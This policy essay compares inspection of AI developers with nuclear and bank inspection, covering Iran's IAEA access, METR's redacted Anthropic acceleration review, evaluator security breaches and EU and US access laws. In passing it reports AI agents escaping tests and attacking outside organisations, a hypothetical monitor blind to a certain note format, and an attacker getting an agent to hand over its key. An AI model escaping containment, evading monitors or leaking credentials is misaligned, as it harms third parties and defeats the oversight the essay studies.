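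American law and practice offer several ways to keep inspectors independent of the organizations they inspect. Nuclear inspectors rotate between plants. Senior bank examiners who leave the government must generally wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. Audit firms must disclose relationships that might affect their judgement. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, including a waiting period before they join a developer they assessed. Members of the evaluation organization who are based elsewhere could also review the resident team's findings from time to time.

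These remedies would be hard to staff because the field is small. Placing six evaluators at each of six developers would take 36 people, and rotation would require others who could learn each company's systems before the first team left. Waiting periods could also discourage good candidates, because the developers are among the main employers for people with these skills. Outside review of the findings may be the easiest remedy to adopt at first, since it does not require the resident team to move.

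### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors keep most of their results current between visits by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that what they checked has not changed. Suppose inspectors measure the uranium in a container in January, close it with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving a trace, and set up a camera to record the room. In April they return, find the seal intact and review the pictures. They can then rely on the January measurement without opening the container.

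In nuclear inspections, seals, cameras and repeat visits each cover weaknesses in the others. A seal protects one container but does not record what else happens in the room. A camera can record people moving equipment, but it may fail or lose its view. Inspectors have to come back to check both and to collect any recordings that the equipment does not transmit. If they find a broken seal and a failed camera, they can measure the uranium again, but they may still be unable to tell whether somebody removed and returned it in the meantime.

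Sealing works best for things that are not supposed to change. Evaluators could use a hash like a seal on a model's weights, but if the developer is still training the model, legitimate updates will keep changing the hash. Monitoring agents at work is more like keeping a camera in a workshop, where inspectors expect activity and need a record of it.

### Iran since 2021

Iran accepted unusually close monitoring under a 2015 deal with six world powers. The IAEA measured uranium and also watched the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began dropping its commitments the next year. On February 23, 2021, it stopped carrying out the rest, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never formally brought into force.

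For a time, some monitoring equipment stayed in place, but Iran did not give the IAEA the access it requested. In remarks quoted by Crisis Group, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that confidence in continuity of knowledge had been declining. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges and their key parts, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate. It says it can never restore that record.

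Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement still applied, so inspectors kept measuring its enriched uranium. They last visited the underground plant at Fordow on June 10, 2025. Three days later Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

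The IAEA estimates that when the attacks started, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. By the agency's measure, the total was about ten times what might be enough for a first bomb, although Iran would normally enrich it further before making one.

Inspections partly resumed that autumn. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement the day after his statement. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). New American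 and Israeli attacks began on February 28, and the agency again stopped its inspections.

In June the United States and Iran signed an outline agreement, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, as reported in Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). President Trump declared the agreement over on July 8, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November report.

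In that report, dated November 13, 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Four Western governments told the Board there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites.

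Iran says that threats of further attack make normal inspections impossible. On November 29 its nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

A legal right of access did not prevent this gap. Iran's refusal was one cause, but the attacks had also made it unsafe for inspectors to stay. The safeguards agreement did make the gap visible, because the IAEA could publish the date of its last visit to each plant and the amount of uranium it could no longer account for.

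Inspectors could recover some of the knowledge they have lost if they return to Iran and measure whatever uranium it shows them. If they find only 400 kg of the most enriched material, though, they will have to work out whether the rest is under rubble or somebody removed it. Centrifuges are harder to account for. Iran had more than 20,000 installed at its declared enrichment plants before the attacks, but the IAEA does not know how many others Iran has made since February 2021. Even if inspectors counted every machine at the declared plants, they could not tell whether Iran had kept some elsewhere.

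An AI evaluator who returned after six months could test the current model, but would have to rely on surviving records to learn what the company's agents had done in the meantime. A duty to keep records would have to cover important checkpoints as well as transcripts, because nobody can test a checkpoint that the company has deleted. If the company also sent evaluators a hash of each day's log, they could later confirm that nobody had altered the log since then, but not that it was complete to begin with.

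## What evaluators must keep confidential

Access agreements determine both what evaluators may see and what they may tell the public. A developer can let evaluators read a complete, unaltered log but forbid them to publish any of it. The evaluators can then be fully convinced of a conclusion that readers have to accept on their word, although this is an improvement on relying on the developer's word.

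### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI developers use their current models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and why. It published its conclusions a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data.

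Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written and spending figures for AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, according to passages of the report that thezvi quotes. In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

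METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

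That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Their scores made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, which nobody could have seen from Anthropic's public releases.

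METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

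### What readers could not see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions included the analysis of possible obstacles. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some deletions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

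Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. METR acknowledged that the public could not weigh this evidence and had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That judgement matters because the published figures leave room for a sceptic to estimate 1.1 or an alarmed reader 2.9. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on about two, partly because of evidence outsiders have not seen. The team was not unanimous, and outsiders cannot tell whose reading of that evidence was better.

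Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might also give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

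This is a better argument than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, because publishing the cause of a dangerous speed-up could help others reproduce it. However, a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and readers cannot tell which motive applies without seeing the deleted text. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was also preparing for its initial public offering. Still, the company let METR publish an awkward conclusion less than two months after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

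METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had already told the public. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but said that the pace had not yet doubled. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

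The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The more important omission was Anthropic's admission that the true figure might exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report learned of the omission only because METR had seen both versions and Anthropic did not stop it from comparing them in public.

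### Redaction statements and their limits

METR now attaches a redaction summary statement to such reports, disclosing whether the developer used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. For its risk report on four developers, METR could say that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

The scope of a developer's right to redact is a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but removed nothing. About two weeks later, when it had the right to redact only non-public information, it removed most of the key evidence on acceleration from another review. The October review was brief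 and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets.

These statements cover only what the evaluators saw and wanted to publish, not information the developer withheld from them or evidence it left out of its own reports. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

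Charnock and colleagues propose that developers in embedded assessments be allowed to remove sensitive details, but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic accepted similar terms in October 2026 for METR's employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, still need its approval to publish. The acceleration assessment began earlier, under separate terms.

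The rule is easy to apply when evaluators can report a finding without revealing confidential details. Suppose they discover that a monitor ignores any agent that writes its notes in a certain format. The developer can reasonably redact the format from the report, because an attacker could exploit it, while the evaluators still publish that the monitor has a serious gap that the company has not yet closed.

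Sometimes an evaluator's finding is itself one of the developer's secrets. Suppose most of a developer's speed-up came from one training method that its AI agents had invented and that any rival could copy. The method would be the most alarming evidence in the report and also the company's most valuable secret. NDTV's source described this overlap as a key sticking point in the negotiations. Evaluators could wait to publish the details until the secret was less valuable, but by then the finding would be less useful too. They could also show the evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether it supported the conclusion.

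### What developers stand to lose

The law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A developer that shows one to outsiders without a confidentiality agreement may therefore lose both the secret and its legal remedy. The risk is greater with evaluators who work for several competing developers. An evaluator who knows that one company spent six months on a failed method could carelessly mention it to another company and save that company six months of work.

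Developers also fear what evaluators might find. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessment may uncover improprieties that harm the company's reputation or create legal risks. A confidentiality agreement gives only partial protection, because a court can order an evaluator to hand over its notes. Sharing a lawyer's advice with outsiders can also end its legal privilege, which protects it from disclosure in court. This may be why Anthropic withholds legally privileged documents from METR. It also withholds customer data.

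Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture, which may hinder the evaluators more. METR's trust in monitoring written reasoning depends partly on how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and the architecture directly affects that. METR can test the model or ask Anthropic, but it cannot check the answer against the design.

A thief may also find it easier to attack an evaluator than a developer. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher's app, written mostly by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key it used to reach a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the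 attacker used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. Nobody noticed because METR's ordinary tests use so much computing, and METR had no way to limit spending on the key.

The second attack, in May, came closer to sensitive material. Hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR was accidentally exposing a database through its public website. The database was meant to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any non-public data.

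METR called both incidents near misses. In March it had kept the researcher away from sensitive models, which limited what the attacker could steal. In May that separation had partly broken down, and METR's security depended on the attackers not noticing a flaw that somebody else found. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A small nonprofit that holds keys from several leading AI developers is an attractive target, and those developers have good reason to ask about its security before they give it more.

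### Codenames, laptops and clean rooms

In February 2026, before either attack, METR (2026) published an account of its precautions. It checks the backgrounds of new staff and rehearses awkward questions with them. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its output. Staff must use approved devices to reach most systems. The March attacker bypassed these controls because the researcher had put a METR key on a machine they didn't cover. METR has since tightened its rules on putting keys on such machines.

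METR's policy also warns staff that they can give away a secret by denying something. If an employee tells a journalist that METR has no access to new models from three developers and then declines to answer about a fourth, the journalist can guess that METR has access to the fourth developer's model. The policy also warns staff about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An evaluator who knows when a model will be released, or how good it is, could profit from that knowledge. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, buying or selling them based on such knowledge could be a crime.

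Evaluators who work on site have to store less sensitive material themselves. Developers can also keep them physically away from unrelated work, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. In a clean room, which is stricter, evaluators read sensitive files on the developer's machines, without an outside connection, and leave with only the notes that the developer has checked. However, the evaluators' notes or their activity on the company's laptops can show the developer which leads they are following. Private conversations with staff, which METR has asked developers to allow, are useful partly for this reason.

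Secrecy can also lower the quality of the evaluators' work. If only three people at METR may read a model's transcripts, their colleagues cannot catch their mistakes. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. For instance, outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company is close to building a model that can do a certain task. Some of the best-informed people in the field therefore have to stay out of public arguments about the subjects they know best.

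### Secrecy in nuclear inspection

IAEA inspectors work under stricter secrecy rules than most AI evaluators. Under the 1972 model agreement, the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may give specific information about a state to its Board and to staff who need it for their work, but to hardly anyone else. It may not publish even a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards unless the Board approves and the states concerned agree. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises without taking them away, much as an AI evaluator would in a clean room.

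A state must also consent to each inspector, although under the Additional Protocol it is taken to have consented if it does not object within three months. Iran used this power in September 2023 to exclude several inspectors. Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Even so, a state can only reject inspectors the IAEA has proposed, while an AI developer under a voluntary arrangement chooses its own evaluators.

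States have had reason to be suspicious of inspectors. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. The commission that replaced those teams hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. Hackers can also steal information from inspectorates. In 2012, they took experts' contact details from an old IAEA server.

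Under the Additional Protocol, a state may request managed access to stop knowledge useful for making weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state might cover a control panel or keep inspectors a few metres from a machine, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

Inspections of plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges show how an operator can protect secrets while giving inspectors access. The inspectors need to know whether a plant that should enrich uranium to no more than 5% is making weapons-grade material instead. The operator needs to hide the design of its centrifuges, which is valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants a bomb. In 1983 the IAEA and the main owners of the technology agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. Inspectors examine the pipes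 between the centrifuges, because weapons-grade production would normally need a different layout. Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive parts, but probably not to rearrange the pipes between hundreds of machines. Inspectors now also take samples of particles.

AI evaluators could use the same method for a narrow question, such as whether a developer penalised a model for writing about deception. They could choose several training runs and read the code that assigned rewards, with unrelated parts covered. The developer would have to convince them that the covered parts were unrelated. Nuclear specialists largely agree on the signs of weapons-grade enrichment, but AI researchers often do not know which detail of a training run explains a model's behaviour. A broad question, such as why a whole company is speeding up, is harder still, because almost any of the covered material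 might be relevant.

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a more ambitious solution, called an information barrier. An instrument would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green light if it met agreed criteria or a red light if it did not, so the inspectors would never see the secret measurements. But the country that owned the plutonium had to be sure that the instrument revealed nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged the result. The governments never put the system into use. An AI version might be an agreed program that searched a developer's logs and returned only the number of alarms that nobody had reviewed. It would suit questions that both sides could define exactly in advance, but they would have the same difficulty trusting the program.

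The public sees only a small part of what nuclear inspectors learn. The IAEA publishes an annual statement of its conclusions but gives its detailed safeguards report to governments in confidence. It sends reports on difficult cases such as Iran to its Board of Governors first, although they often leak within hours and the Board may release them later.

### Secrecy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on officials who obtain information from AI developers. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Independent experts who examine a model for the Commission are also bound to secrecy.

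The duty has exceptions. Authorities can exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and the Act refers to an EU trade-secrets law that protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Journalists can ask the Commission for its documents, but it may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An expert who reads a developer's source code under legal powers may therefore be no freer to publish it than METR is.

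The duty to delete data reduces the harm from a later theft, but it could make findings harder to recheck. Suppose officials clear a model in March, delete the transcripts in June and learn in September of an incident that casts doubt on their conclusion. They would have to ask the developer for the transcripts again, and the developer might not have kept them.

### More evidence for the public, or only for officials

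A law can give inspectors access without giving the public any evidence. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its reactor inspection reports, leaving out security details. Bank examination reports are confidential, and even the bank generally may not publish its own. Amodei chose bank supervision as his model for embedded evaluators, but the public learned far more about Anthropic from METR's redacted report than it normally learns about a bank from examiners. Examiners knew about the whistleblower complaints at Wells Fargo in 2010, but the public did not learn what they knew until 2017.

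The public can still benefit indirectly if more people who are qualified to challenge a conclusion see the evidence for it. The IAEA's Board includes governments that distrust one another, so some of its members have a reason to challenge an unsound conclusion. The full case for METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration has not had a comparable test. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would add readers Anthropic did not choose, but each new reader also increases the risk of a leak.

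A legislature could reduce that risk by sending the full text to a second team of specialists and requiring them to publish whether they agreed and how confident they were. It could also require every evaluator to publish the scope of the work, main conclusions, any disagreement within the team and whether the redactions mattered. None of these disclosures would reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

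A duty to publish would have to bind the government as well as developers, because the administration has already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

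## What the law now requires, and what follows a refusal

A developer that dislikes where a voluntary examination is heading can usually end it, and the terms may keep the public from finding out. For example, METR described the terms for the risk report on AI agents inside four companies, published in May 2026. A company could leave for any reason before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began and left.

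### Silent exit

Suppose 20 developers begin an assessment, and ten of them have a serious weakness in their monitoring. Six of those ten leave when they see what the evaluators are likely to find. One developer without the weakness also leaves, to save staff time. The evaluators publish their results for the remaining 13, of which four have the weakness. Every sentence in their report could be accurate, yet readers would see a rate of 31% when the rate among all 20 developers was 50%.

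Readers need to know how many developers left, though not which ones, to work out how wrong the published rate might be. If the evaluators disclosed that seven had left, readers could calculate that the true rate must lie between 4 out of 20 (20%), if none of the seven had the weakness, and 11 out of 20 (55%), if all of them did.

A company that can leave without embarrassment also has some influence while it stays, because the evaluators know it could leave. In METR's pilot, companies had less of this influence after approving their information, because none of them could veto the final report.

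METR was asking companies to join an untried process, and some might have refused if leaving meant bad publicity. If only two companies had joined on those terms, the public might have learned less from the report than from one covering four companies that could leave quietly. Publishing only the number of departures would be a reasonable compromise, although with so few frontier developers, outsiders might guess which companies had left.

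When a company listed in the United States dismisses its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The auditor must then state whether it agrees with the company's description. An AI developer that stops working with an evaluator has no such duty unless its contract creates one.

### Depending on goodwill

METR acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. One resulting compromise was silent exit. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

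METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway. The redactions are harder to judge because METR noted one only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without any sign in the text. METR stands by its conclusions, and a reader has no particular reason to think them wrong. But the companies probably come across somewhat better than they would have in a report by an evaluator that did not depend on them for future access.

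The lack of comparisons between companies may be the largest loss. If readers could see that one company monitored its agents much less thoroughly than the other three, that company would have a strong reason to improve. METR wants future assessments, including its own, to follow clearer standards on what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

A developer can also delay access without refusing it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to a Mythos model until September, more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. IAPP, an association of privacy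 professionals, reported that a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in May that the Commission would ensure access to Mythos if necessary once its legal powers began in August. The Commission has not said whether those powers led to ENISA's access.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It does this through a department called the AI Office, which can start by asking a developer for information. According to *Article 91*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act, the developer must then supply the documents the Act requires it to keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must include its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

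If the answers are not enough, the AI Office may examine the model itself. It may also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult a board of representatives from the member states first, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to examine the model.

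Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which would stop the developer from working out which leads they are following.

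This is a full legal right of access, and on paper it allows deep access, but it covers only a particular model that the Commission has decided to examine. Neither article mentions unannounced visits or searches of company offices, and the developer learns from the request what the Commission wants and by when. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026), and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

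A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for refusing an evaluation, misleading the Commission and breaking the safety rules, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding a violation. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

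Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can do more than impose fines, but the legal texts suggest it can. Christoph notes that Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The implementing regulation also allows an urgent order to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told the legal news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. He makes a stronger practical point that people might still reach a restricted model over the internet.

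Punishment is likely to be slow. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the law required. That case took almost two years, and a new AI model may be obsolete in that time.

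The AI Office is also small. It began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web, and a report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts could help, but the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but most evaluators with deep experience of frontier models got it through agreements with developers, so the rule could count against many of the people best able to do the work.

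### Private evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives private evaluators a larger role than the Act does. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models for systemic risks, and to give the testers enough access, information and time.

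The promise has two exceptions. A developer need not bring in outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks it has already assessed. It may also proceed without them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

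After release, signatories also promise free access for a suitable number of outside evaluators, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. These evaluators should be able to test the most capable version and a version with the fewest safeguards, and to see the written reasoning of both. Signatories promise not to sue them for good-faith testing that follows the agreed rules. This protects researchers against the legal threats that some have faced.

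Under the Code, a developer makes its promises to the Commission, so an evaluator it turns away cannot demand access. The evaluator can complain to the AI Office, which may then use its own powers. Developers have some practical reason to sign, because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information. Christoph calls Meta the most prominent developer that has not signed.

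### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission first used these powers to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, MLex reported in early September 2026. The first test of the Act's reach concerns attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out on other organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

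The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. Each company had replied to two requests by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

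When the first documents disappointed the AI Office, it did not have to accept them or rely on the companies' goodwill to get more, as it would have under a voluntary arrangement. The outcome is still uncertain because the Act may not cover what happened.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by ETO, a technology policy observatory. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that escapes without anyone planning it and attacks a real company does not fit that definition well, so the exemption may still cover it.

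The Commission has offered two arguments for applying the Act anyway. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act gives this some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a commercial product might therefore be covered, but a research model used only for hacking tests is less clearly covered.

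The other argument depends on the incident's effects. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This would cover the worst incidents, but it would give the Commission a right to inspect only after something had gone wrong, and an inspector's main purpose is to find the weakness before that happens.

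People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a narrower argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Its advantage is that it concerns what the companies did before the escape. Developers of the most powerful models on the European market already have a duty to assess and reduce the risks from developing those models.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law changed if the exemption does cover escaped models. OpenAI said it never meant to release the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the exemption protects such models until they cause damage, the EU's right of access does not cover some of the models that most need examining.

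### American states and the duty to hire an auditor

No U.S. federal law gives outsiders a general right to examine frontier models. Three states have laws on the largest developers, mostly requiring them to report on themselves.

| Law | In force from | What large developers must do | Access for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | None required, but the report must state how far outsiders took part in the assessment |
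| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Through the audit |

These laws are still useful to evaluators. A published framework gives them something to test, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If California's attorney general suspects that a company has lied, a lawsuit can force the company to produce records. But a lawsuit requires a reason for suspicion and may take years, so it is a poor substitute for inspection.

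The penalties are also small for the companies concerned. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an audit, but it did so by making the developer hire an auditor, which is different from giving the auditor a right of access. Suppose a company's safety framework promises to monitor its "high-risk" agents, and the company decides which agents those are. An auditor could correctly confirm that the company monitors all 200 agents on its list without seeing the 300 it left off. To find those, the auditor would need to examine the whole system and ask why the company defined "high-risk" as it did.

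A legislature can write a right of access into an audit law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. A platform still chooses its auditor and may prefer an undemanding one, but it cannot lawfully withhold important records from the auditor it hires. For AI, a law could add a duty to report every change of auditor and the reason for it, so that an auditor's departure could not go unnoticed.

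### Britain and China

Britain has perhaps the most experienced government evaluators, but they have no legal right of access to AI systems. The AI Security Institute receives models under voluntary agreements, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand, it broke no law and faced no penalty. The institute's influence comes from its staff's skill at finding flaws that developers want to know about. That influence lasts only while a developer expects to gain more from the advice than it loses through delay or an unwelcome result.

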